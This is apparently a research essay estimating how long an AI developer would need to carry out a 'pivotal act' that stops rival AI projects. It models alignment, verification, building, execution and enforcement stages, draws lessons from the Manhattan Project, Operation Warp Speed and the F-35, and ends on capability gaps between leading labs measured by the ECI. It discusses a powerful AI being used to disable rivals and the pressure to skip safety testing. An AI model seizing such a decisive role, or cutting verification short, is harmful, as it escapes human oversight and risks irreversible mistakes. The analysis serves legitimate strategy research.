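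Some people who think about pivotal acts argue that stopping every rival may still give the winning project little extra time, because people inside it can have their own reasons to hurry.

They give the example of a group that has enhanced its members' intelligence and built a limited AI that removes all outside competition. The group plans to study its next, much more powerful AI for as long as necessary before launching it. But its newest members discover that the enhancement has changed their values, and that they will lose their say in what the AI is for if the others find out. So they press for an immediate launch, using a goal that nobody has examined properly. Because they are the smartest people in the group, they may well persuade the rest.

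The same thing could happen in ordinary politics. Suppose launching the powerful AI takes a two-thirds majority, and 70 per cent of voters favour a particular design. If that share falls by one percentage point a year, the design's supporters have a little over three years before they can no longer win the vote. They may launch a design they know is risky while they still can, even though no rival is catching up.

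Reserving the term "pivotal act" for acts that buy ample time wouldn't make the hurry less dangerous, and Arbital's definition includes uploading fifty researchers, who might still fail. A project could reduce this danger because it has more control over its own members than over its rivals. Before the act, its members could agree on who decides, how long any new design must be under review, and what protection the losing side would have. The limited AI could refuse to help with a launch until the review was over.

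This would probably help but wouldn't remove the problem. People who expect to lose under the rules have a reason to break them, and a long review gives them more time to try. If the developer hasn't settled the rules before the threshold, negotiating them could also take up part of the lead. The example of the enhanced group depends on many specific assumptions, so it is weak evidence that such pressure is likely, but it does show that a leader could run out of time while its enforcement still holds.

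### Low, middle and high estimates

These estimates are illustrations, as before. They assume that any agreement the act needs is already in force, and they leave out the time people take to decide.

| Case | What the act involves | Carrying it out | Starting enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | orders from a few cooperating governments | a few days | under 2 months | 2 months |
| Middle | a campaign at several hundred sites | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
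| High | a campaign in many reluctant countries, with new monitoring devices | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

In the low case, governments shut down the largest sites, and trained inspectors reach them on the 40-day schedule. In the middle case, the campaign takes as long as 50 teams would need to cover 600 sites. Starting enforcement then takes the 120 days in the draft treaty, plus two months for a few difficult sites. The total equals the time it took to remove Syria's declared chemicals.

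The high case allows a year to get into every relevant site and two years to fit monitoring devices to existing chips, assuming engineers have already developed the devices. Inspectors needed about the same three years for Iraq's chemical weapons. A leader could avoid most of the two-year fitting period by accepting a shutdown in the meantime.

All three cases assume that no major power keeps the inspectors out by force. If one does, enforcement may never start, as the United States found with the Baruch Plan.

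## The Manhattan Project as a model of parallel work

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is probably the best-known case of a government spending money to save time. Its leaders thought Germany might be ahead, so they pursued several solutions to the same problem at once and started later steps before anyone had shown that the earlier ones worked. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) traces both techniques through the project's history.

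Pursuing several solutions at once helps when nobody knows which will work or which will be quickest, and overlapping steps saves time when one would normally have to wait for another. An AI developer short of time would want to do both. A solution that goes unused wastes only its own budget, but a mistake in an early step can spoil all the work already built on it.

Project managers today seldom explore several solutions in parallel. Lenfle and Loch's *Lost Roots* contrasts the famous early projects with the usual practice now, in which a team defines its goal at the outset and then goes through a series of phases and approvals. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* compares the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the missile programme that produced the PERT planning method. Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the design process, while the Manhattan Project's managers explored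 different solutions at the same time because they couldn't foresee what would go wrong.

### Why Conant kept every method

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, because its atoms are about one per cent lighter than the others. Plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor, and in early 1942 nobody had built one that worked.

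James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, supervised the research for the government. In the spring of 1942, five methods of producing the material looked equally promising. Conant wrote to his superior, Vannevar Bush, that the methods would certainly take different amounts of time, and that unforeseen delays might put six months or a year between them. He warned that dropping some of them at that point might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

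Conant's argument depended on how close Germany was. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, he reasoned that the Germans had started in 1939 with the same facts and could be as much as a year ahead, though hardly more. He thought a three-month delay might be fatal if a dozen bombs could decide the war, but that there was much less reason to hurry if they couldn't. He also wanted to avoid public complaints from scientists who might be disappointed if he cancelled their work.

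A committee recommended on May 23 that the government continue with all the main methods, and President Roosevelt approved this on June 17. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview* records Conant's 1965 account that the recommendation was the committee's and contained an important "if". The committee favoured an all-out effort if the urgency justified one, and only the president could judge that. The Americans paid for speed because they believed Germany was ahead, but Germany never got a reactor to work.

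Conant was right that picking a single method early was risky. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers, and the centrifuge, which spins it. Eleven months later the project abandoned the centrifuge. Its parts kept failing because of severe vibration, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Gaseous diffusion survived the same review, even though the group working on it hadn't yet produced any uranium-235. If Conant had picked a single method at the end of 1941, he could easily have picked the centrifuge.

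### Building before the research was finished

In September 1942 the army put General Leslie Groves, an engineer, in charge of the project. On October 5 he asked the scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material each bomb would need. He expected an estimate accurate to within 25 or 50 per cent. They told him they were probably right within a factor of ten, so if they said 100 pounds, the true figure could be from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

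Groves ordered factories without knowing how big they should be, when an ordinary project would have stopped to do more research. He had already approved the purchase of 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on September 19, more than three months before Roosevelt formally authorized the project, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*. By November the leaders had also decided to skip the pilot phase, in which engineers normally run a small plant before they design a large one. Physicists in Chicago did not achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction until December.

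The chemical company DuPont took this furthest at Hanford, in Washington State, where it built the reactors and chemical plants for plutonium. It designed and built the site while it was still developing the equipment and scientists were still doing the underlying research. Work began in January 1943, but DuPont didn't settle on a chemical process for extracting the plutonium until June. At the same time, it built a prototype reactor at Oak Ridge as part of a pilot plant for plutonium, but it started on Hanford without waiting for the pilot plant's results.

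Groves later wrote, "Always we assumed success long before there was any real basis for the assumption." The dates allow a rough estimate of how much time overlapping the work saved on the plutonium path. Hanford took a little over 20 months from the start of work to the start of production. The prototype reactor began producing on November 4, 1943. If DuPont had waited until then to start work on Hanford and taken just as long, Hanford would have started production in mid-July 1945, about when the project tested its first plutonium bomb and more than nine months later than it actually did.

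| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17, 1942 | Roosevelt approves work on all the main methods |
| November 1942 | The project drops the centrifuge |
| January 16, 1943 | Work starts on the Hanford plutonium plant |
| February 13, 1943 | Work starts on the electromagnetic plant for uranium |
| March 1943 | Work starts at Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory |
| June 1943 | Work starts on the gaseous diffusion plant for uranium |
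| November 4, 1943 | The prototype reactor starts production |
| April 1944 | Los Alamos receives the first reactor-made plutonium |
| July 1944 | Los Alamos switches to a new plutonium bomb design |
| September 27, 1944 | Hanford starts production |
| January 1945 | The gaseous diffusion plant starts production |
| February 28, 1945 | Los Alamos freezes the new design (probable date) |
| July 16, 1945 | Trinity, the first test |
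| August 6 and 9, 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

The methods of producing fissile material cost far more than planned. In May 1942 the planners expected each to cost about $100 million, according to Scherer. By the end of 1945 the government had spent about $512 million on the gaseous diffusion plant, $478 million on the electromagnetic plant and $390 million on Hanford. Los Alamos cost about $74 million.

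The project was also late, despite having nearly unlimited money, several of the best physicists alive and every time-saving measure its leaders could think of. In May 1942 its scientists thought they might have six bombs by July 1944. They tested one device in July 1945, after almost 38 months instead of 25. Conant commented that the forecast "was wrong by a year". A planner who already assumes parallel and overlapping work still needs to allow for a delay of this size.

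### The crisis of 1944

Los Alamos worked on three bomb designs and gave them very different priorities. The top priority was the gun, which fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, expected it to work with either material and put most of his people on the plutonium version. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to have ready during the war.

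Until the spring of 1944 the laboratory had only tiny samples of plutonium, made in a particle accelerator in California. In April it received the first plutonium from the prototype reactor. The atoms in it split spontaneously five times as often as those in the earlier samples. At that rate, a chain reaction would begin before the gun had brought the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. The scientists repeated the measurements until July and got the same result.

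Uranium enrichment was also going badly. Neither the electromagnetic plant nor the gaseous diffusion plant had come close to the enrichment the bomb required, and every delivery date had slipped. The project could now make plutonium but had no bomb design that could use it, and it lacked enough enriched uranium for the gun-type bomb.

Overlapping the work had put the investment in Hanford at risk. DuPont had been working on the plant for 18 months, and it was about to produce a material that the main bomb design couldn't use. Implosion, the other technique, saved the investment. A group had been working on it since 1943, so Oppenheimer had something to switch to, and in two weeks he reorganized the whole laboratory around it. He kept the plutonium gun as an option at first. On July 18 he told Groves that the measurements were new and might be wrong, so for the next month the laboratory should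 be able to return to the gun without losing more than a month.

Los Alamos then took seven more months to freeze a design. Some of its scientists had doubted that implosion was possible. If they had been right, the plutonium path would have failed, and Hanford would probably now be a standard example of why not to build a factory before the research is done. People study the Manhattan Project because it worked, so it is a biased guide to how often such gambles succeed.

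Scientists had measured plutonium made in cyclotrons as well as they could, but it lacked the property that ruined the gun, which only reactor-made plutonium had. Tests on weaker AI models could mislead a developer in the same way if the threshold system has faults that its predecessors didn't have. Plutonium from the prototype reactor revealed the problem five months before Hanford started up. An AI developer might get no such interval unless it trained an intermediate system and studied it first.

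### A plant in 90 days

The solution for uranium came from thermal diffusion, a method that the project had rejected. Uranium gas or liquid flows between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter atoms drift towards the heat. Bush had reconsidered the method in 1942 and decided against it, but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to work on it for the Navy, outside the project.

In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested that Groves use thermal diffusion as a first step rather than compare it with the other methods. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants would work better if they started with slightly enriched material. Groves gave the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, about 21 copies of the Navy's pilot plant. Twenty-one other firms had already turned the job down, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

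Ferguson broke ground on July 6, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. The National Park Service's *S-50 Liquid Thermal Diffusion Plant* says construction took 69 days and that the rush led to a higher accident rate than at the other uranium plants. Production started in early 1945, so the time allowed by the deadline was less than half the time between Oppenheimer's suggestion and a useful supply of uranium.

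The 90-day figure also leaves out most of the preparation. The Navy had studied the method for three years and had been building its pilot plant since January 1944. According to Atomic Archive, the steam came from a power station that the project had nearly finished for the gaseous diffusion plant. Ferguson was fast because it started with things others had already built, as xAI did with its first Colossus data centre. An AI developer that wants to build something in 90 days needs a tested design and a power supply before it starts.

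By April 1945 the project had worked out the best arrangement, which was to put uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant. The three methods had begun as competitors but were now consecutive steps in production. Lenfle considers this the most important thing earlier writers on parallel work had missed, because they assumed that a manager has a fixed list of options and eventually picks one. Groves and Oppenheimer also combined options, moved people between them, and brought back one they had rejected.

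The plants were easy to combine because each produced the same substance at a different level of enrichment, so the output of one could go into the next without anybody having to redesign either. Some of an AI developer's work is similarly easy to combine. For example, two factories that make the same robot part can both supply one assembly line. Alignment methods are harder to combine, because a remedy for one fault can make another worse.

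Secrecy probably made such combinations harder to find. Conant recalled that only he and one other scientist, Richard Tolman, could visit every site, since everyone else was supposed to know only what their own job required. Thermal diffusion was also at a disadvantage because it was a Navy project, while the Army ran the Manhattan Project. At Los Alamos, by contrast, Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting where scientists discussed each other's work. A developer trying to hide a decisive act from its rivals would face similar pressure to divide its staff, and would lose some of the ideas that come from people seeing the whole problem.

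### How many approaches are worth trying

After the war, economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, cited the bomb project to argue against planning new weapons completely before anyone knew what would work, which they thought the Air Force was trying to do. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, the best design is very uncertain, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

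Scherer sets out an example that Nelson published two years later. The Air Force wants a new fighter plane. Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design turns out to be good, in which case finishing it takes another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise it takes another 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force can test several prototypes at once and then continue with a good one, if there is one. With *n* prototypes, the chance that all of them are bad is 0.6ⁿ, so:

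- expected time in months = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ
- expected cost in millions of dollars = 50 + 10*n* + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

| Prototypes | Expected time | Time saved by adding the last one | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 months | – | $90.0 million |
| 2 | 50.8 months | 7.2 months | $88.0 million |
| 3 | 46.5 months | 4.3 months | $90.8 million |
| 4 | 43.9 months | 2.6 months | $96.5 million |
| 5 | 42.3 months | 1.6 months | $103.9 million |

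The second prototype saves both time and money, because it makes an expensive bad design less likely. Each additional prototype saves less time than the one before and raises the total cost. If a month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three. RAND's economists found more generally that the benefit of adding another approach falls quickly beyond three or four.

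Scherer objects that Nelson never considered trying the designs one after another. If the Air Force tests up to three in turn and stops at the first good one, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Testing three at once therefore costs about $10 million more and saves 19 months, a trade that a developer with plenty of money and a short lead would willingly make.

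The limit of three or four prototypes depends on each design having a decent chance of success. If the chance were 10 per cent instead of 40, there would still be a 66 per cent probability that all four prototypes were bad. DuPont made 81 different compounds in the search that led to nylon. If alignment is as poorly understood as its more pessimistic researchers believe, a developer might need to try dozens of approaches.

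The parallel approaches would also have to differ from one another. Nelson's formula assumes that one design's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, and Scherer warns that an organization may favour the same broad approach in all its trials. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did something similar when working on sycophancy. If a thousand agents share one mistaken assumption, running them is closer to trying one approach than to trying a thousand.

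Managers of parallel projects also have to decide when to stop the weaker approaches. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe the strategy as continuing with two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible. They studied real projects and a simulation, and concluded that managers could collect the cost data needed for this decision and that ignoring the data was expensive. Nelson wanted to drop the weaker approaches while the work was still cheap. Groves, who thought time mattered more than money, built full-scale factories for several methods.

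Even he could do this only because the government put the project ahead of other war work. Conant remembered a tremendous struggle over priority for labour and materials, with senior officials who thought the project was wasting resources that everyone else needed. An AI developer's parallel teams would compete for the same chips and for the few people able to judge their results. Automated researchers make it easy to add teams, but don't make it easy to check the teams' work.

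### The steps that stayed in order

In Nelson's example, the plane takes at least 40 months however many prototypes the Air Force builds, because testing a prototype has to come before finishing the design. Trying several approaches in parallel protects a project against choosing a slow one, but the steps still have to happen in order.

The same is true of aligning an AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three alignment methods has a 40 per cent chance of working in three months and otherwise takes 12. A developer that tries one of them needs 8.4 months on average, and a developer that tries all three at once needs 4.9. But if verification then takes two months, both developers still need that extra time.

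The Manhattan Project kept one such step, a full test of the implosion bomb, despite the hurry. The design was so uncertain that Oppenheimer asked for the test, and Groves reluctantly agreed, although it would use up scarce plutonium. The bomb was tested at Trinity, in New Mexico, four and a half months after the design freeze, and it exploded with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The gun-type uranium bomb was much simpler, and the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. How much the scientists tested a design therefore depended on how well they understood it, and nobody understands a threshold AI system as well as they understood the gun-type bomb.

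If the Trinity test had failed, the project would have lost one plutonium core and the time it took to find the fault. The failure would have been obvious, and Hanford was making more plutonium. The project had enough for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki 24 days later. An AI developer can also repeat a failed test, but it can't count on a second try at a decisive act once a misaligned system has begun it.

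The Trinity test did have one conceivable outcome that nobody could have repaired. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it wouldn't, and later work supported his result. They knew enough about how nuclei react to settle the question on paper, but no one can yet do a similar calculation for the aims of a capable AI.

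## Which stages can overlap, and the totals that result

An AI developer could start a stage early if it needs only a design (a settled description of what to make) or a forecast that the earlier work will succeed, but would have to wait for test results if the stage needs proof that the earlier work succeeded. In the Manhattan Project, DuPont started building Hanford before anyone had chosen the chemical process it would use, but the United States didn't use the implosion bomb until a test had succeeded.

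### What each stage needs from the one before

| Stage | Depends on | What it needs | Can it start early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Align | a trained version of the system | Partly, using unfinished versions |
| Build | Align | a design for the equipment | Yes, once the design is settled |
| Build | Verify | a forecast that the system will pass | Yes, at the risk of waste |
| Execute | Verify | proof that the system is safe to use | No |
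| Execute | Build | working equipment | Only where the equipment is ready |
| Enforce | Execute | a design for the preparation, and a finished act for the start | Preparation only |

Some verification can happen during alignment. Anthropic has outlined a procedure in which researchers audit a system at several points during training, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as needed, and try again. This lets them find some faults early and get their tests working before the final version exists, though that version still has to pass its own tests.

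A developer can start building equipment before alignment is finished if the equipment's design doesn't depend on how the AI turns out. Almost any version of the AI could use cameras and data centres. Buying a machine that only one version can control is riskier, because the developer may have to retrain or abandon that version.

A developer can also settle a design early by making it more generous than necessary. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), on the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, describes a company that chose a tolerable dose that was likely to work, knowing it might be higher than necessary, instead of taking the time to find the lowest effective dose. An AI developer might similarly order twice as many computers as it expects to use.

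Execution has to wait until the system passes verification. It also needs working equipment, though a campaign could begin at the sites where equipment is ready. Enforcement can't start until the act gives inspectors access, but the developer can train them, draft the rules and list the sites months ahead.

Someone also has to decide to go ahead. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, decisions about pausing and about handing work over to AI depend strongly on how safe the systems are, so the people in charge would want to see the verification results first. There is little evidence on how long these decisions would take. One vaccine company told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing its mid-stage trial results before starting the final trials, but spent three weeks during the pandemic. One month seems a reasonable allowance for the decision to act. The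 calculations below assume this step starts only after both verification and building are finished, so it adds one month to every total.

### From 31 months to 14

Suppose, for illustration, that aligning takes nine months, verifying four, building 12, executing two and starting enforcement four. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed very soon* uses a scenario by the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky in which a fictional company has between six months and two years. The 13 months for aligning and verifying fall within that range.

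The developer crosses the threshold at month 0, having prepared nothing beforehand. The table shows what happens as the developer overlaps more of the work. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Schedule | Verification passed | Building finished | Act finished | Enforcement starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage in sequence | month 13 | month 25 | month 27 | month 31 |
| Building starts at month 0 | month 13 | month 12 | month 15 | month 19 |
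| 3 months of enforcement work done early | month 13 | month 12 | month 15 | month 16 |
| Half of verification done during alignment | month 11 | month 12 | month 14 | month 15 |
| Building takes 1 month instead of 12 | month 11 | month 1 | month 13 | month 14 |

Starting to build at once saves 12 months, far more than any other change. Working on enforcement early saves three. Doing half of verification during alignment removes two months from that chain of work, but the total falls by only one, because building then becomes the critical path and the act has to wait for it.

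Perhaps more surprisingly, cutting building from 12 months to one, as in the last row, saves only one month, because aligning and verifying still take 11. A developer that spent heavily to build faster would save very little time unless it also shortened the safety work.

The calculation behind all the rows except the first is:

- total = max(*A* + *V*, *B*) + *X* + *F*

*A* is the time for alignment, *V* is the time for verification remaining after alignment, *B* is the time for building, *X* is the time for execution, and *F* is the time for enforcement remaining after the act. For the 15-month schedule, the calculation is max(9 + 2, 12) + 2 + 1 = 15. Including the month for the decision, the five totals are 32, 20, 17, 16 and 15 months.

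In the 15-month schedule, aligning and verifying the system can run only one month late without delaying enforcement. If the system fails a test and the repair and retest take three months, verification ends at month 14 and enforcement starts at month 17, two months late. The same failure would add all three months to the 31-month sequence, but that schedule is so long that the developer may have lost already.

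### What an early start is worth

Building early is a gamble, because alignment or verification may force the developer to change the design. The expected saving is:

- expected saving = (1 − *p*) × *o* − *p* × *r*

Here *o* is the head start in months, *p* is the chance that the early work is wasted, and *r* is the extra delay if it is. The extra delay might come from removing the wrong equipment or waiting for a new place in a supplier's queue. With a 12-month head start, a 30 per cent chance of waste and a three-month extra delay, the expected saving is 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 3 = 7.5 months.

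The head start counts only the months that starting early can cut from the schedule. In the illustration, building starts 13 months earlier than it would in sequence but takes only 12 months, so starting early saves at most 12. If aligning and verifying took only five months, starting a 12-month build at once would save at most five.

On average, an early start saves time if *p* is below *o* / (*o* + *r*), which is 80 per cent in this example. A developer with plenty of money might therefore start building even if it thought the design would probably have to change.

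If the developer overlaps only the building, the project takes 23.5 months on average, but any single attempt takes either 19 months, if the early work is usable, or 34, if it isn't. In the second case, the developer starts again at month 13 and needs 15 months to build, then six to execute and start enforcement.

The better choice depends on the length of the lead. With a lead of 24 months, the early start has a 70 per cent chance of finishing in time, while working in sequence has none. With a lead of 33 months, working in sequence succeeds, while the early start has a 30 per cent chance of failing. So a developer that knew it had the longer lead would do better to wait for the test results, even though waiting takes longer on average.

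Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney argued in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (1997) that careless overlap can raise costs and make an ordinary product worse when tasks depend on each other in complicated ways. Companies often hear that they should overlap tasks as much as possible. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* explains the framework's two factors, which are how much the information from the earlier task is still changing and how much rework a change causes in the later task. For example, a factory may make a mould to specification and then have to alter or remake it because the designers changed the product. In the formula, unsettled information raises *p*, and a mould that takes a long time to replace raises *r*.

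### Vaccines made before the trials ended

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, supported six vaccine candidates of several kinds. The companies began large-scale manufacturing while their clinical trials were still running. By January 2021, five of the six candidates had started phase 3, the large final trials of whether a vaccine works, all before finishing phase 1, the small first trials for safety. At least half of the companies had also entered phase 1 without completing certain animal studies, because they relied on earlier vaccines made with the same technology or ran the animal studies alongside the trials.

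The first Americans received an authorized vaccine on December 14, seven months after the announcement. According to GAO, three of the vaccines had emergency authorization by August 2021.

Overlap on this scale was expensive. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that, before the trials were complete, the government provided more than $18 billion for development and for hundreds of millions of doses. But a failed vaccine would mainly have wasted money. Throwing away its doses wouldn't have slowed the other candidates' trials, so *r* was probably small.

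In March 2020, researchers at the University of Queensland planned to run full-scale manufacturing of their COVID-19 vaccine alongside the trials, without waiting for evidence that it worked. Their own account, *Disease X ver1.0*, calls this financially risky. The university and its manufacturer, CSL, abandoned the vaccine that December after a first trial with 216 participants. The trial had found no safety problem, but the vaccine could make people test positive for HIV when they didn't have it, according to InDaily Queensland's *Queensland vaccine trials abandoned over ‘false positives to HIV’* (2020). The Australian government cancelled an order for tens of millions of doses. By then, according to CSL's *Update on The University of Queensland COVID-19 vaccine* (2020), CSL was already making about 30 million doses of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine, so Australia had a substitute on the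 way.

Vaccine makers can estimate *p* from past trials. *From Bench to the Clinic* cites an analysis by Wong and colleagues of clinical trials from 2000 to 2015, in which about a third of vaccine candidates for infectious diseases passed every trial phase and reached the public. Of those that reached phase 3, 85 per cent won approval. A company that starts mass production at the beginning of phase 1 therefore has roughly a two-thirds chance of wasting its work, compared with about 15 per cent if it waits for phase 3. Waiting reduces the risk but also shortens the head start. An AI developer can make the same trade-off but has no comparable record for estimating the odds.

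Even in an emergency, the companies kept some steps in order. All six tested their vaccines on small groups before moving to large trials, and the first two to win authorization had completed phase 3 analyses showing about 95 per cent efficacy. But those two emergency authorizations rested on less safety evidence than usual, with a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, when an ordinary licence application typically includes at least six. The companies kept monitoring the participants afterward, and regulators could have stopped the vaccinations if something had gone wrong. A developer can't save verification time this way before a decisive act, because later evidence would come too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

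Starting production early also didn't guarantee enough doses. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. One factory waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. An AI developer that starts building at month 0 would face similar waits for supplies.

### Fighter jets built before testing

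The F-35, an American fighter jet, is a much less successful example. The Defense Department had bought 58 by 2010, when flight testing was 2 per cent complete, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*. Later tests found cracks in the airframe and a defective arresting hook, the part that catches a wire when the jet lands on an aircraft carrier. Engineers had to redesign parts, and the department had to pay for changes to jets it already owned.

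By the end of 2012, the programme office expected to spend about $900 million reworking the first four yearly batches, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 American jets in them. It forecast another $827 million for the next six batches. James Drew reported for FlightGlobal that the Pentagon later estimated the cost of such repairs at $1.69 billion, close to the sum of the two earlier figures.

Despite the early start, the jets delivered by the end of 2012 were 11 months late on average. GAO largely blamed the overlap between testing and production for the poor cost and schedule record of the first four contracts.

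Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the F-35's early production "acquisition malpractice". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Concurrency Was Acquisition Malpractice*, he said officials had trusted their design tools and simulations so much that they didn't expect testing to reveal problems. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it assumed that real tests would only confirm its system's good results in simulations.

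TIME objected that no threat had justified the F-35's hurry, since the military could have improved its older jets while it waited. The objection is fair, because overlap is worth its drawbacks only when the time it saves has some use. The Manhattan Project also built before it had finished testing, but its overlap was easier to justify because Groves thought he was racing Germany.

The early production was partly useful because workers and managers learned from it. The labour needed at the main plant for an Air Force jet fell from about 149,000 hours in May 2011 to about 94,000 in December 2012. The Defense Department also cut its near-term orders, which left fewer jets to repair when a test went badly. A developer could likewise start with a small batch of machines, to learn how to build them with less labour and have fewer to repair after a failed test, then increase production once the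 system had passed its first tests.

Some of the F-35's problems lasted much longer. Lockheed Martin had delivered jets that departed from the contract's specifications in hundreds of ways. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that 475 of 830 types of departure were still unresolved in March 2025. Programme officials attributed them largely to the decision to develop and produce the jet at the same time. Production also ran ahead of a later hardware and software upgrade, so by May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 jets that weren't ready for combat. The original development programme ended more than a decade late. But parts shortages and immature designs also contributed to the F-35's delays, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without the overlap.

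The main difference between the vaccines and the jets was whether testing could change the product. A vaccine trial tested a fixed product, so the company could either use the doses it had made or throw them away. The F-35's tests kept leading to design changes, and every jet already built then needed work. Data centres and ordinary cameras are more like the vaccine doses, because they don't usually need altering when the AI fails a test. Robots designed around one version of the AI are more like the jets.

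### The totals for short and long stages

The same calculation works with the low, middle and high estimates for each stage. The verification times here include failed tests and repairs, and the few days of execution in the low case count as zero.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
| Verify | 1 month | 5 months | 12 months |
| Build | 4 months | 18 months | 48 months |
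| Execute | 0 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Start enforcement | 2 months | 6 months | 24 months |

As in the illustration, the developer can do three-quarters of the enforcement work early and half of the verification during alignment. The totals are:

| Schedule | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage in sequence | 8 months | 35 months | 108 months |
| Building starts at month 0 | 6 months | 27 months | 84 months |
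| Three-quarters of enforcement work done early | 4.5 months | 22.5 months | 66 months |
| Half of verification done during alignment | 4.5 months | 22.5 months | 66 months |
| Same overlaps, but nothing to build | 2 months | 10 months | 36 months |

Including the month for the decision, the fully overlapped totals are 5.5, 23.5 and 67 months, or 3, 11 and 37 months if there is nothing to build. The first three totals assume that none of the early building is wasted. In the middle case, building early then saves eight months. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the early work is wasted and causes a three-month delay, as before, the expected saving falls to 4.7 months.

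The low and high columns are extremes in which every stage goes well or every stage goes badly. Mixed cases are more likely, since an act that needs little equipment often needs more cooperation. Suppose an act needs only four months of building but has to reach many reluctant countries, so execution and enforcement take as long as in the high case. With the middle estimates for aligning and verifying, it takes 23.5 months, not counting the decision, which is about the same as the middle column. An act that needs a whole new industry but only a few government orders takes 48.5 months, nearly all of it for building.

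Doing half of the verification early saves no time in any of the three main cases, because building takes longer than aligning and verifying combined. In the middle case, the system passes verification ten months before the equipment is ready, even if none of the testing overlaps with alignment. The developer could use those ten months for further tests without delaying the act, and would save no time by cutting the tests short. If there is nothing to build, every extra month of testing delays the act by a month, so the pressure to skip tests would be greatest for the acts that need the least equipment.

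## How far apart the leading American developers are

Since early 2024, when one American developer has set a new record with a public model, another has usually matched it in about three months. This is a rough estimate based on release dates and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Unreleased models could be closer together or further apart.

### What an ECI score means

A single benchmark, or standard test, can't track progress for long, because good models soon get nearly everything right. The ECI therefore combines many of them, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a technique from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

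- expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the difficulty is 145.4 and the slope is 0.21, models with ECIs of 140 and 150 should score 25 and 72 per cent. With the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, they should score 39 and 59 per cent, which makes the benchmark worse for distinguishing them.

Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the test results, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores mean nothing by themselves, but Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

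Old scores can shift as new results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 points in the data for September 1, 2026, but 162 in a comparison two weeks later.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The best models without this ability improved by six points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar pace of about 15 points a year since April 2024.

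Each score also has a 90 per cent uncertainty interval. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous leader, scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). If the errors in the two scores were independent, the chance that Fable 5 was the more capable model would be about 61 per cent. The models took many of the same tests, so the errors are probably related and the ranking may be somewhat more certain than that. Still, an error of three points in one model's score is equivalent to two and a half months of progress at the usual pace.

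### Turning points into months

There are two ways to turn a gap in scores into a gap in time. The look-back method finds the date on which any model first reached the follower's score, and counts the months from then until the follower got there. The division method takes the follower's distance from the best current score and divides it by the yearly gain:

- lag in months = 12 × gap in points / 14

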